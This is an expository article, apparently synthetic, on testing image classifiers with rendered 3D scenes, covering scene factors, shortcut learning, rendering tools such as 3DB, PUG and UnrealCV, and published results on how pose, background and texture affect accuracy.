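# Testing vision models with rendered scenes: controlled changes of pose, lighting, background and occlusion

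## Scene factors, shortcuts and the difference between rendered and real images

Researchers can use rendered scenes to test computer vision models, which are programs that label images or find objects in them. A rendering engine computes a picture from a description of a three-dimensional scene, so researchers can produce many pictures of one object that differ in a single respect, such as the angle of the object or the colour of the light. They compare a model's answers across these pictures to find the conditions under which it fails and to work out which parts of an image its answers depend on.

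Suppose a researcher renders a 3D model of a coffee mug standing upright on a table in even light. A classifier, a model that picks one label from a fixed list, labels the image "coffee mug". The researcher then turns the mug upside down, leaves the table, lamp and camera where they were, and renders the scene again. Now the classifier picks "lampshade", although the object is still a mug. Only the mug's position changed, so the turn must have caused the error. Explaining why it did is harder.

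### Changing one input of the renderer

A renderer works like a mathematical function. If x is the image and g the renderer, then

x = g(object, pose, size, light, background, camera, ...)

Each input to the renderer g is a scene factor, meaning one adjustable property of the scene. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) writes its test images as a function of these factors. It separates the factor under study from the settings over which the test is repeated (which object, which lighting) and from the constants, such as the kitchen furniture and the camera's focal length. If f is the classifier, the test of a mug's pose compares f(g(upright, rest)) with f(g(upside down, rest)), where "rest" stands for the other inputs and is the same both times.

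In causal inference, setting one input by hand is called an intervention. A photo collection usually allows only selection. Someone who wants to know how a classifier handles upside-down mugs can search for photos of them, but upside-down mugs tend to stand on draining boards and upright ones on desks, so the two sets of photos differ in background and light as well as pose. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) distinguishes three cases for pictures of faces: selecting images that happen to have an attribute, generating images after a change to that attribute, and changing the attribute in one particular image, which is what the mug test does.

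Analysing existing photographs and experimenting on synthetic images can lead to different conclusions about the same kind of model. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) examined the sources of error in classifiers that assign a gender to a face. Its analysis of an existing photo benchmark identified skin colour as a significant factor. Its experiment, which varied the attributes of synthetic faces, found no significant effect of skin colour but did find effects of hair length, age and facial hair. The classifiers relied on hair length, and when the analysis didn't control for it, that reliance looked like a bias against dark-skinned women. Even so, if the classifiers mislabelled dark-skinned women more often in the photographs, that disparity remains, whatever cue caused it.

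Backgrounds raise the same difficulty. *PUG* (2023), which presents image datasets that researchers at Meta and Mila rendered in a video-game engine, notes that the viewpoint or time of day of a photograph is hard to change afterwards. Even in photo datasets that group objects by background, each photograph has a different background. If a classifier misses an elephant in a museum, it is unclear whether the museum or that particular elephant caused the error. Rendering the same elephant asset (a 3D model that an engine can load) on a road and then in the museum isolates the effect of the museum.

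Even in a rendering engine, changing one factor can change others. Turning the mug moves its shadow and may hide its handle. These changes follow from the turn and count as part of its effect. Enlarging the mug in the picture always leaves less of the table in view.

To measure such effects researchers need a starting point, the canonical setting: the reference value of each factor, usually the familiar one, such as an upright object in even light. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, take as canonical whichever value dominates the training images. A one-factor-at-a-time test changes a single factor and holds all others at their canonical setting. The robustness gap is the accuracy that the change costs:

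robustness gap = accuracy in the canonical setting − accuracy with the factor changed

Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned eleven pretrained models on rendered objects, updating all their weights. In the canonical setting, the models then labelled on average 82.7 percent of new objects correctly. Varying the pose lowered accuracy by 50.0 percentage points, to about 33 percent, while varying the colour of the light lowered it by 3.2 points.

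A weak model can have a small gap in percentage points because it has little accuracy to lose. The same researchers also ran a linear evaluation, training only a final linear classifier on each model's frozen features. MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images, had the smallest pose gap, at 13.8 points. CLIP, which learned from about 400 million captioned images, had a gap of 42.4 points. But MAE classified only 21.1 percent of the canonical images correctly, so it lost about 65 percent of its accuracy, while CLIP started from 72.2 percent and lost 59 percent of that.

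Domain shift is a difference in kind between a model's training and test images, for instance X-rays from two hospitals, or photographs and renders. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a model's behaviour on rendered images and on matching real ones. Usage varies between fields. The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) uses "simulation-to-reality gap" for any discrepancy between a simulated thing and its real counterpart, including discrepancies in the images. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) uses "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and real environments and "performance gap" for the difference in results. The sim-to-real gap of a vision model is a performance gap in this sense. It can be small even when the renders look artificial, if the artificial features do not affect the model's behaviour. Similarly, the robotics survey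 states that an exact copy of the world is unattainable, but also unnecessary if a robot's control program tolerates the differences.

### Three explanations of a failure

The classifier that missed the upside-down mug may have relied on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes the label true. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In its training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same layout but drops to random guessing when the shapes appear elsewhere, because it learned to use position. Position, shape and even the number of white pixels all predicted the correct label in the training pictures. A convolutional network,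 which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have learned this shortcut, so a model's design affects which shortcuts it can learn.

Classifiers can learn the same kind of shortcut from photographs. Cows mostly stand on grass, and classifiers can fail to recognise a cow on a beach. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a tool for rendering test scenes, reports a possible shortcut for mugs. The classifier did worse when the inside of a rendered mug was visible. Mugs in ImageNet, the large set of labelled photographs it had learned from, usually have coffee in them, so the classifier may have relied on the coffee to recognise mugs.

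Alternatively, the model may have seen too few such views. If nearly every mug in its training data stood upright, the data contain little information about how a mug looks from below, and the model can fail even without a misleading cue. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by raising the share of training images with non-canonical settings from 5 to 95 percent. The gaps shrank as the share rose, though those for pose and size were still large when half the images varied. Varying some object classes in training did little to help other classes unless they were very similar.

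This is good evidence that exposure matters, but it does not rule out shortcuts, because varied training images also break the link between a cue and a label. The two explanations differ more clearly in the mistakes they predict. A model that has seen too few views misses objects, while a model that relies on a shortcut also finds objects that are not there. Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

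A model may also fail because rendered images look different from photographs, whatever the pose. Ruiz and colleagues report that ConvNext-T, a convolutional network, labels 82.1 percent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly but only 24.7 percent of their rendered kitchen scenes. This gap overstates the effect of rendering, since many of those scenes show objects that are turned, shrunken or half hidden. Leclerc and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They rendered one 3D model for each of 16 ImageNet classes, in an easy pose on a white background, and compared accuracy on these images with accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same class.

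| Class | Accuracy on easy renders | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | 13.4% | 42.0% |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84.0% |
| Lemon | 100.0% | 76.0% |
| Baseball | 100.0% | 66.0% |

Rendering evidently does not always lower accuracy, and a plain background may well make some objects easier to recognise. When each class has only one 3D model, low accuracy on a class may also come from an unusual example, such as an unusual mug. *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) checks that its 3D models are recognisable by having a search program adjust the camera, light and background until a classifier gives the right label. At least one of the three classifiers recognised all but five of the 2,618 objects. Those five were mostly long objects such as trains, and they became recognisable once the camera could move closer. Because the search looks for favourable scenes, this shows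 that the objects can be recognised, but not how well they are recognised in ordinary scenes.

In the mug example, the classifier got the upright render right, which is evidence that the rendered look is not the whole cause of the error. It could still be part of the cause. With odd-looking glaze, the classifier may only barely get the upright mug right, so that turning the mug causes an error that the same turn would not cause with a photographed mug.

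When a model fails to recognize a rendered upside-down mug, the right response depends on the cause. If the model has seen too few upside-down mugs, more of them in the training data would help. If it relies on coffee to recognize mugs, it needs training images of empty mugs and of coffee without mugs. If the rendering caused the failure, the model may need no repair, and the failure isn't evidence that it would fail on photographs. Researchers try to separate these causes with statistical controls and with photographs of real objects in the same poses.

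### Origins of the method

Controlled image sets began with real objects. To make the NORB dataset, LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004), in *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, photographed fifty toys on a turntable, ten each of four-legged animals, human figures, airplanes, trucks and cars. A computer set the turntable's angle (36 steps), the height of the two cameras (9) and the lights (6 combinations), which gave 194,400 images. The researchers wanted a benchmark in which "no hidden regularity can be used", so they painted every toy the same bright green, started each at a different angle, and scaled all of them to a common size in the image because the airplanes were mostly bigger than the human figures.

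A convolutional network trained on half of the toys mislabelled 6.6 percent of the images of the other half, compared with 30.2 percent for a linear classifier. With cluttered backgrounds and extra objects in the picture, the network's error rate rose to 16.7 percent. The toys and lamps were real rather than rendered, although the researchers cut the toys out and pasted them onto backgrounds by computer. The drawback was that every new object or camera height would have required more studio work.

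Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, used rendered images to challenge the photo benchmarks of their day. They built a deliberately simple model from filters that imitate the first stage of visual processing in the primate cortex, with no mechanism for handling changes in position, size or pose. On Caltech101, a popular set of photographs in 102 categories including a background category, it scored 61 percent after 15 training images per category and 67 percent after 30, where chance was below 1 percent. These scores matched or beat the leading systems. They then tested the model on a seemingly easier task, telling rendered cars from rendered planes. As they let the objects vary more in position, scale and rotation, its accuracy fell to chance, 50 percent.

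Pinto and colleagues concluded that the photographs had been the easy test. In Caltech101, backgrounds correlate with categories and photographers framed most of the shots, so a model can score well without being able to recognise an object from many views. They argued that a rendered set may be more natural because it covers more of the world's variation with the same number of images. Their model was trained and tested on renders, so a shift from photographs to renders, which complicates later work, cannot explain its failure. Too little training data does not explain it either, since raising the number of training images from 100 to 1,530 per category brought only mild gains. But they varied all the viewing parameters together, so their result does not show which one reduced performance most.

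Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, moved from a model's answers to its insides. They rendered thousands of 3D models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds, gave the images to three networks that had learned from photographs, and recorded the features, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network computes from an image. They then split the features into parts. Let F be the features of an image, measured as a difference from the average image. For two factors, such as viewpoint and style (which chair it is), they write

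F(viewpoint, style) = F₁(viewpoint) + F₂(style) + Δ(viewpoint, style)

F₁ is the average of F over all images with a given viewpoint, and F₂ is the average over all images of a given chair. The remainder, Δ, is the interaction, the part of the effect of changing both factors that their separate effects do not predict. Because a renderer can produce every chair from every viewpoint, the variances of the three parts add up to the variance of F, so each part has a definite share of it.

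In AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, the average share due to viewpoint (rotation, position and size) fell from 26.4 percent in the earliest of the three layers studied to 15.6 percent in the latest. The share due to style rose from 28.2 to 49.4 percent, and the interaction fell from 45.0 to 35.0 percent. The later layers thus respond less to where an object stands and which way it faces, and more to which object it is. The shares don't measure how often the network gets the label right, and a factor with a small share can still cause errors.

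Aubry and Russell also checked their finding on real images, using ETH-80, which contains photographs of 80 objects from 41 viewpoints each. Between the same two layers of AlexNet, the share due to rotation fell from 35.4 to 29.5 percent, and the share due to style rose from 21.6 to 30.5 percent. The trend was in the same direction as in the renders but much weaker, and the dataset was too small for Aubry and Russell to vary much else.

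## How rendering engines build and control a test image

A rendering engine starts from a mesh, which is a list of points in space and the triangles that connect them. The mesh sets the object's shape, and a material sets its colour and gloss. *Blendify* (Guzov, Petrov and Pons-Moll, 2024) presents a Python library for the 3D graphics program Blender that can colour a mesh in three ways. It can apply one colour throughout, give each point its own colour and blend these across the triangles, or use a texture, which is a flat image that the engine wraps around the object. Wrapping requires a UV map, which assigns each point of the mesh a position in the image.

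The material also determines how the surface reflects light. *NViSII* (Morrical, Tremblay and colleagues, 2021) describes a renderer from NVIDIA whose materials have sixteen parameters. A surface looks like velvet at full roughness and like plastic at zero roughness, and other parameters make it look like glass or metal. A second texture can add fine relief without adding triangles.

The scene then needs at least one light, with a colour, a strength and a position, and a camera. In NViSII every light must have its own mesh, because a light source with no size is physically impossible. Many programs still offer such point lights, which cast unnaturally sharp shadows. The camera has a position, a direction and a focal length, and in some engines an aperture that blurs whatever is out of focus. Even a simple scene takes some work to describe. Guzov and colleagues needed more than 70 lines of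 code to render one rabbit through Blender's own Python interface.

### From scene to pixels

For every point that the camera sees, the engine has to work out how much light travels from there to the camera:

light towards the camera = emitted light + Σ (incoming light × reflected share × cos θ)

The sum (strictly an integral) runs over all directions from which light can arrive. θ is the angle between each direction and the perpendicular to the surface, and the material determines the reflected share. The incoming light is hard to compute because much of it has bounced off other objects first, and the same formula applies at each of them.

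Rasterisation avoids most of this work. The engine projects each triangle onto the image, finds the pixels it covers and keeps the nearest triangle at each pixel. It then computes the colour mainly from the lamps and approximates shadows, reflections and bounced light. Graphics cards can do this many times a second, which is why video games use it.

Path tracing follows light backwards from the camera. The engine sends a ray through a pixel, picks a random new direction each time the ray hits a surface, and continues until the path reaches a light or the engine stops it. Each path gives one noisy estimate of the pixel's colour, and the engine averages many of them. The noise falls with the square root of the number of paths, so halving it takes four times as many. A sample script for NViSII specifies a 512 by 512 pixel image with 1,024 paths per pixel, or about 268 million paths. NViSII saves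 time by tracing fewer paths and smoothing the grainy result with a neural network, which may also remove some fine texture.

The extra computation helps mostly with shiny and transparent objects. Morrical and colleagues note that the simple renderers that come with robot simulators support neither glass nor reflective metal, so a steel kettle can't reflect the kitchen around it. Blender includes both kinds of renderer. Cycles does path tracing and EEVEE renders in real time, according to Digital Production's *Blender 5.2 LTS lands with node physics* (2026).

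### 3DB: controls, search and logging around Blender

3DB, the testing tool by Leclerc and colleagues, renders images with Blender by default. They chose Blender as a compromise between ease of use, accuracy and speed. Users can replace it with Mitsuba, a research renderer that simulates light more accurately, or with Panda3D, a game engine that is faster but less realistic.

To test a classifier on mugs with 3DB, a user supplies the mug's mesh and some environments, then lists the controls, the tool's term for the scene factors it can vary. 3DB comes with more than ten types of control, and a user can add another by writing a function that takes the scene and some parameters and returns a changed scene. Leclerc and colleagues suspected that the classifier relied on coffee, so they wrote a control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. One of them went from the hypothesis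 to the finished chart in less than a day.

Some controls change the scene before Blender computes the image, and others change the finished image. If a control turns the mug before rendering, Blender recomputes its shadow and highlights. Changes to the finished image, such as added blur or noise, take little computing time because they need no new render, but they don't account for the scene's geometry. For example, a black square pasted over the finished image hides part of the mug but casts no shadow on it, while a box placed in front of the mug in the scene can both hide part of it and cast a shadow on it.

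3DB then uses a search policy to choose which combinations of values to render. The built-in grid policy works through the listed values, and users can write their own policy to search for worst cases. A central program sends each chosen scene to a worker, a process on one of many machines. The worker renders the image, runs the vision model on it and returns the model's output, which 3DB writes to a log file.

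Blender can also produce other maps of the same scene, such as the distance of every pixel from the camera. 3DB uses one of these maps, the UV map, to trace each pixel back to a spot on the object. Leclerc and colleagues used these traces to draw heat maps on the objects, showing how accurate the classifier was when a given part was in view. This is how they noticed the problem with the mug's interior.

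The dashboard is a web page that reads the log files. The user can make any parameter an axis of a heat map, fix it with a slider, or average over it. For example, a user could plot accuracy by tilt and zoom, averaged over all backgrounds, and then switch to a single background without rendering anything again.

Rendering takes most of the time. Scenes with a detailed background took about 15 seconds per image, but 3DB processed around 100 images a second, which implies about 1,500 renders running at once. When Leclerc and colleagues replaced the workers with dummies that rendered nothing, the system averaged 415 images a second, so the central program did not limit its speed.

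### PUG: a compiled Unreal environment

*PUG*, from researchers at Meta and Mila, did more of the work in advance. It imported assets from two online marketplaces into the editor of Unreal Engine 5, a game engine, and used Unreal's visual scripts, called blueprints, to make the scene adjustable. It then compiled the whole environment into a stand-alone Linux program that runs on an ordinary GPU cluster.

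Once it is running, the program receives instructions over WebRTC, a protocol that web browsers use for video calls. Users describe a scene in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, through the accompanying Python library, TorchMultiverse. A request might specify an elephant at 1.3 times its normal size, with a grass texture, in a museum, seen by a camera at 45 degrees. The program sets these values, freezes the scene and returns the image. At 512 by 512 pixels, this takes about one second on a V100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU.

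The PUG: Animals dataset contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 environments, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, for a total of 215,040 images, which 64 GPUs rendered in about an hour. At one second per image, a single GPU would need two and a half days. At 15 seconds per image, the time 3DB takes for detailed scenes, a single worker would need 37 days. The hardware and scenes differ, so this is not a fair comparison of the engines, but it illustrates how rendering time per image limits the number of factors a test can combine.

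PUG is fast but less flexible than 3DB. A request can change only what the blueprints expose, so the researcher would have to return to the Unreal editor to add a new kind of change, such as filling a mug with coffee. In 3DB, the researcher would write a new Python function.

The researchers also considered using image generators to make test images, but objected that these models sometimes ignore part of the prompt, so an image may not match its label. Image generators have improved since 2023, but renderers still have an advantage because they build the image from a scene description that also serves as its label.

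### Other tools and their upkeep

Before PUG, Qiu and Yuille (2016) linked Unreal Engine 4 to computer vision with *UnrealCV*, a plugin that adds a small server to any game compiled with it. A Python or MATLAB program sends the server text commands, such as `vget /camera/0/rotation` to read the camera's rotation, or a command beginning with `vset` to move an object or dim a lamp. As a demonstration, they moved the camera around one sofa in a virtual living room. A detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the viewpoint, although people could easily find the sofa from all of these angles.

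*ThreeDWorld* (Gan, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) is a platform built on the Unity game engine that renders images and simulates physical interaction. *Kubric* (Greff and colleagues, 2022) generates annotated videos and other image data, and can spread the work over thousands of machines. BlenderProc lets a script set or randomly sample materials, lights and camera positions in Blender.

| Tool | Engine | How a script controls the scene | Openness | State in 2026 |
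|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnrealCV | Unreal | Text commands to a compiled game | Open source | UnrealZoo extends it |
| ThreeDWorld | Unity | Programming interface for scenes and physics | Simulator closed source as of 2023 | Minor updates and bug fixes only |
| Kubric | Blender 2.93, with PyBullet for physics | Python scripts, run in a software container | Open source | Last recorded change in mid-2025 |
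| BlenderProc | Blender 4.2.1 | Python scripts run inside Blender | Open source | Newest release over a year old |
| NViSII | Its own path tracer, on NVIDIA's OptiX | Python code that can edit the scene between images | Open source | Unclear |

Blender 5.2 came out on 14 July 2026 and will be supported until July 2028 (Blender, 2026), but the research tools built on Blender have fallen behind. Kubric still uses version 2.93, and Ecosyste.ms' *Kubric*, an entry in an open-source software index, lists 17 changes to Kubric's code in a year. BlenderProc 2.8.0 moved to Blender 4.2.1, and Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of BlenderProc2* lists nothing newer than a small fix from about the same time. ThreeDWorld is in what its developers call long-term support.

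A test that depends on an old renderer version, such as Blender 2.93, can reproduce its earlier images as long as that version still runs, whereas updating the renderer can change every image slightly. For new work, an old version lacks newer features and is harder to install.

UnrealCV has the clearest successor, UnrealZoo. UnrealCV's last numbered release was in October 2017, according to GitPedia's *Unrealcv*, and its installation notes now refer users to UnrealZoo for ready-made worlds. *UnrealZoo* (2025) offers more than 100 Unreal environments and an improved plugin, UnrealCV+, that handles commands in batches. Version 3.0 of UnrealZoo runs on Unreal Engine 5.6. It is designed to train and test agents that move through a world, so someone who wants still images of mugs would use only a small part of it.

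### Where control leaks

All these tools let a script change one setting at a time. One setting in the software can still correspond to several scene factors.

The clearest case is image-based lighting. The engine surrounds the scene with a panoramic photograph in high dynamic range, a format that records how much brighter the sun is than the shade. When a path leaves the object and meets nothing else, it picks up the colour of the panorama in that direction. The same photograph therefore lights the mug and appears behind it. In the renderer function g, a single input then takes the place of both light and background:

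x = g(object, pose, size, panorama, camera)

so a researcher who swaps a beach for a workshop has changed both. Turning the panorama does not help, since the sun turns with the scenery.

3DB uses this method, and Leclerc and colleagues rendered their mug in 408 panoramas. The classifier was most accurate in panoramas tagged as skies, fields and mountains and least accurate in indoor and city scenes. They attribute this to clutter, and they found lower accuracy on backgrounds with more edges. That explanation is plausible, but fields and rooms also light a mug differently, and counting edges does not measure lighting.

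Blender can light an object with one panorama while showing the camera another, so a researcher can separate the effects of lighting and background. With two panoramas, the researcher would render four images, one for each combination. Mismatched combinations look less realistic, as when a mug in full sunlight appears pasted in front of a dim workshop. A panorama also has no floor, so the object floats and casts no shadow unless the researcher adds a surface. For some of their training images, Morrical and colleagues let objects fall onto a plane with a random floor texture, while blendify has an invisible plane that shows only the shadows falling on it.

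A rendering engine can change the viewpoint by turning the object or by moving the camera around it. Turning the object leaves the background as it was, but moving the camera brings a different part of the environment into view behind the object. PUG: Animals changes the viewpoint only through the camera angle, so each new view of an animal also has new scenery. PUG: ImageNet, another PUG dataset, has separate settings for object rotation and camera rotation.

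The supply of 3D models, or assets, also limits these tests. A test can include only classes for which somebody has made or sold a good model, and its results may not hold for the rest. Leclerc and colleagues had models for 16 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. PUG: ImageNet has 724 assets for 151 classes, fewer than five per class on average. They include a vacuum cleaner, a burrito and a cowboy hat but no dog, although ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds. The Meta and Mila researchers also report that the quality of these assets varies significantly. If an asset's creator withdraws it, Meta will host only a newer version of the dataset without it, so scores from different versions may not be comparable.

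Scanned objects can keep traces of the lighting in the room where they were scanned. Photogrammetry builds a 3D model from many photographs, and it tends to store a reflection as if it were part of the object's colour. The old highlight then stays in the same place on the object's surface when a researcher moves the light or turns the object. The rendered image shows the effects of both the original and the new lighting, so the test no longer isolates the effect of lighting. Leclerc and colleagues adjusted the gloss and roughness of their scanned models by hand to make them more realistic.

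Morrical and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such errors using a can of potted meat from YCB, a widely used set of scanned household objects. The can's texture contained highlights from the scan, and nothing marked its top and bottom as metal. They removed the highlights, labelled the metal parts, rendered 60,000 training images and trained a network to estimate the can's position and orientation. On real video frames the network scored 0.462, where 1 is best, compared with 0.314 for an existing network. But the existing network was trained on images from a different renderer, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the repaired texture.

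### Are PUG's factors independent?

The Meta and Mila researchers describe the animals and environments in PUG: Animals as perfectly disentangled, meaning that either can be changed without changing the other. If so, a model that recognises an elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum fails because of the background.

Every animal appears in every environment, at every size and with every texture. The elephant is the same asset each time, so the change from road to museum must have caused the failure.

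If a model does worse when the environment changes, the scenery may not be the cause. An Unreal environment also comes with its own lamps, sky and walls. The 64 environments in the dataset include TokyoDay and TokyoNight, which presumably differ mainly in light, but it treats them as two backgrounds. Its table of factor values lists environment, animal, size, camera angle and texture, but not light. The researchers also say they did not filter out images in which something hides part of the object. An elephant in a museum may be harder to recognise because of the exhibits around it, because the room is dim, or because a pillar stands in the way.

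PUG: SPAR is a dataset for testing vision-language models, which take images and text together. In its pictures of two animals with different textures, the blue or grass-covered animal always stands on the left, so tests with this dataset would miss a model that confuses colours only when the blue animal is on the right.

PUG: ImageNet changes one factor at a time, but not always in the same scene. It tests pose, size and texture on a plain salt flat, and light in an opera house, where it varies only the light's colour, not its direction. All eleven models in the study scored lowest on the light images. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scored 13.6 percent on them, compared with 35.7 percent when size varied. The scores may be low because objects are hard to recognise in the opera house. One of the seven colours is white, so comparing the white-lit and coloured opera house images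 is a fairer way to measure the effect of colour.

It is uncertain how much the mixing of light and scenery distorts results. Changing the colour of the light reduced the accuracy of Ibrahim and colleagues' models only slightly, which suggests that colour contributes little to the distortion. However, those models had been trained further on rendered objects, and brightness and shadow may matter more than colour. To measure the light, researchers could render a plain grey sphere at the animal's position in each of the 64 environments, much as film crews photograph one on set. They could then add the sphere's brightness and colour to the dataset's table and check whether the elephant also goes unrecognised in other places as dim as the museum.

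## Changing one factor at a time for trained image classifiers

Most published figures on how a single scene factor affects trained image classifiers come from three studies. The studies differ in design, and their models are old because they date from 2021 to 2023.

Leclerc and colleagues tested one classifier, a ResNet-18 that labels 69.8 percent of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly. They tested it on renders without further training. To compare backgrounds, they randomly varied the object's position, orientation and size and averaged over these variations, so their figures describe a mixture of scenes rather than changes to a single standard scene.

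Ibrahim and colleagues changed one factor at a time and kept the others at their canonical values. They took 50 objects from each of 54 classes in 3D Warehouse, an online library of 3D models. They rendered each object in 101 poses, 101 positions and 101 sizes, under a spotlight of 101 colours, and in front of 25 backgrounds, which gave about 1.1 million images. They also rendered images with two or all five factors changed, bringing the dataset to roughly 7 million. Before testing a model, they used canonical renders of other objects to train either the whole model or a linear classifier on top of it.

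*PUG*, from Meta and Mila, also changes one factor at a time in PUG: ImageNet. As in Leclerc and colleagues' work, no models were trained on renders. *PUG* reports accuracy for each factor but not for the canonical setting, so readers cannot calculate robustness gaps from its tables.

### Pose and size

Pose cost the most accuracy in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests. The table gives the average robustness gap of their eleven models in percentage points.

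| Factor changed | Gap, linear evaluation | Gap, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Background | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Size | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| Position | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Light colour | 2.1 | 3.2 |

They conclude that fine-tuning hurts robustness, but their figures only partly support this. The gap grew for pose, position and light colour but shrank for background and size. The mean over the five factors rose from 19.8 to 20.4 points, but only because of one model, MAE. Without MAE, the mean falls from 21.0 to 19.4. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy in the canonical setting from 72.3 to 82.7 percent. So despite the larger pose gap, the fine-tuned models labelled about 33 percent of the turned objects correctly, compared with 30 percent in linear evaluation.

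The training might have caused some of the gap, since a model trained only on upright chairs may not recognise chairs in other poses. CLIP offers a check because it can label an image with no extra training, by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a chair". Used this way, the CLIP model trained on 400 million images recognised 30.1 percent of the canonical renders. Its accuracy was 16.0 percent when pose varied, 18.4 percent when size varied, 23.6 percent when the background varied and 28.3 percent when the light's colour varied. Varying the pose still reduced its accuracy by about half, so training on upright renders cannot be the main cause.

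PUG: ImageNet separates three kinds of rotation. Yaw turns an object about its vertical axis, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tips it sideways. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the eleven models and the average for all eleven. Swin and ViT are transformers, which compare patches of the image with one another. DINOv2 is also a transformer, trained on photographs without labels.

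| Model | ImageNet photographs | Yaw | Pitch | Roll | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.0 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.9 | 35.3 | 34.2 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| ViT-Base | 84.3 | 38.0 | 21.8 | 20.5 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 26.6 | 4.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 47.5 | 28.8 | 28.5 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 30.9 | 6.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 51.8 | 29.0 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 4.3 |
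| Average of eleven | 78.2 | 44.4 | 25.9 | 24.3 | 41.0 | 32.9 | 29.3 | 8.5 |

Tipping an object over (pitch or roll) lowered accuracy far more than turning it on the spot (yaw). The six yaw angles include the default view and the pitch and roll angles do not, which slightly favours yaw but cannot explain the difference. Even if the models had recognised every object in the default view, they would have averaged 33 percent at the other five yaw angles, well above the figures for pitch and roll. A natural explanation is that the training data lacked views of tipped objects, since photographs show chairs and cars from every side but rarely on their backs.

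Leclerc and colleagues had found a similar pattern with ResNet-18. Turning or tilting a drill changed the classifier's accuracy a great deal, whereas turning a tennis ball or a baseball made little difference. The balls were a useful control because they look much the same from every side. If the drop had come from a rendering fault that depends on the angle, it should have appeared with the balls too. Their heat maps on the objects also suggested that the classifier recognises a mug better when its bottom rim is in view, which they left as a hypothesis to test.

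The newest large test of ImageNet classifiers found a similar result. Galella and colleagues tested 20 models, from AlexNet to recent transformers, on objects from 100 classes, with 5,000 rendered images of each object. They varied nine factors: the camera's direction around the object, elevation, distance and roll; the light's direction, elevation and power; and the background's hue and saturation. All nine could change from one image to the next, so this was not a one-factor-at-a-time test. They estimated the effect of each factor with regression, which fits a formula that predicts a model's result from the factor values. Camera distance and elevation were the main causes of failure in every type of model.

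The result for distance depends on how far the camera could move. In their pipeline the distance ranges from 1 to 8, so an object appears about an eighth as tall at the farthest distance as at the nearest. In PUG: ImageNet the largest object is only about three times the size of the smallest. Almost any factor will have the largest effect if its range is wide enough, and there is no natural way to compare an eightfold change in distance with a 90-degree turn. The result for elevation is easier to trust because it matches the finding that pitch does more harm than yaw.

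### Background

Leclerc and colleagues first placed their objects in 20 panoramas. Average accuracy on a grey pier was a fifth of that in a factory yard. Accuracy depended on the background much more for the lemon and the orange than for the tennis ball. Their finding that clutter lowers accuracy is based only on the mug, which they placed in 408 panoramas.

Clutter can make an object harder to pick out, but a background can also lead the classifier to a particular wrong label. In front of a pond, the classifier's second most frequent label for the mug was "birdhouse", and on a pavement it was "traffic light", although neither object was in the scene. Clutter alone would cause errors but would not explain why the wrong labels suit the setting, as they would if the classifier were using the background as a shortcut. The effect of a background can also change with the object's size. The classifier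 usually recognised an orange at double zoom but failed to do so in one sunlit mountain scene.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested eleven models, which differed more on background than on any other factor. After fine-tuning, the background gap ranged from 9.8 points for a vision transformer to 44.7 for MAE. They suggest that MAE's large gap comes from its training method, because reconstructing hidden parts of photographs requires learning which scenery goes with which object. That is plausible, but MAE was the only model trained this way, so other differences between it and the rest could also explain the result.

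These studies use different kinds of background. Leclerc and colleagues used panoramas that also light the object, Ibrahim and colleagues used flat photographs, *PUG* used 3D environments with their own lamps, and MAPS, the dataset of Galella and colleagues, uses a plain colour. A plain colour contains no clutter and suggests no setting, so the finding that camera factors dominate in MAPS does not conflict with the large background effects in the other studies.

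### Texture and the contents of a mug

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and other researchers combined the outline of one picture with the texture of another. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the object the texture came from, while people mostly named the shape. Leclerc and colleagues repeated the test with 3D objects, which look less artificial than blended pictures. They wrapped eight objects, such as a teapot and a banana, in seven animal skins, such as zebra and crocodile, and rendered the 56 combinations in many poses.

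Among images that ResNet-18 had labelled correctly with the original texture, the new skin lowered accuracy by 90 to 95 percent, whichever animal it came from. Selecting only correct images exaggerates the drop somewhat, because accuracy starts at 100 percent and any change that disturbs borderline cases lowers it. But borderline cases can hardly make up nine tenths of the images. The wrong answers also support the result, because they matched the skin more often than the object. The pitcher was an exception, most often labelled "vase". Leclerc and colleagues suggest that vases in the training photographs come in so many patterns that the classifier had to learn their shape.

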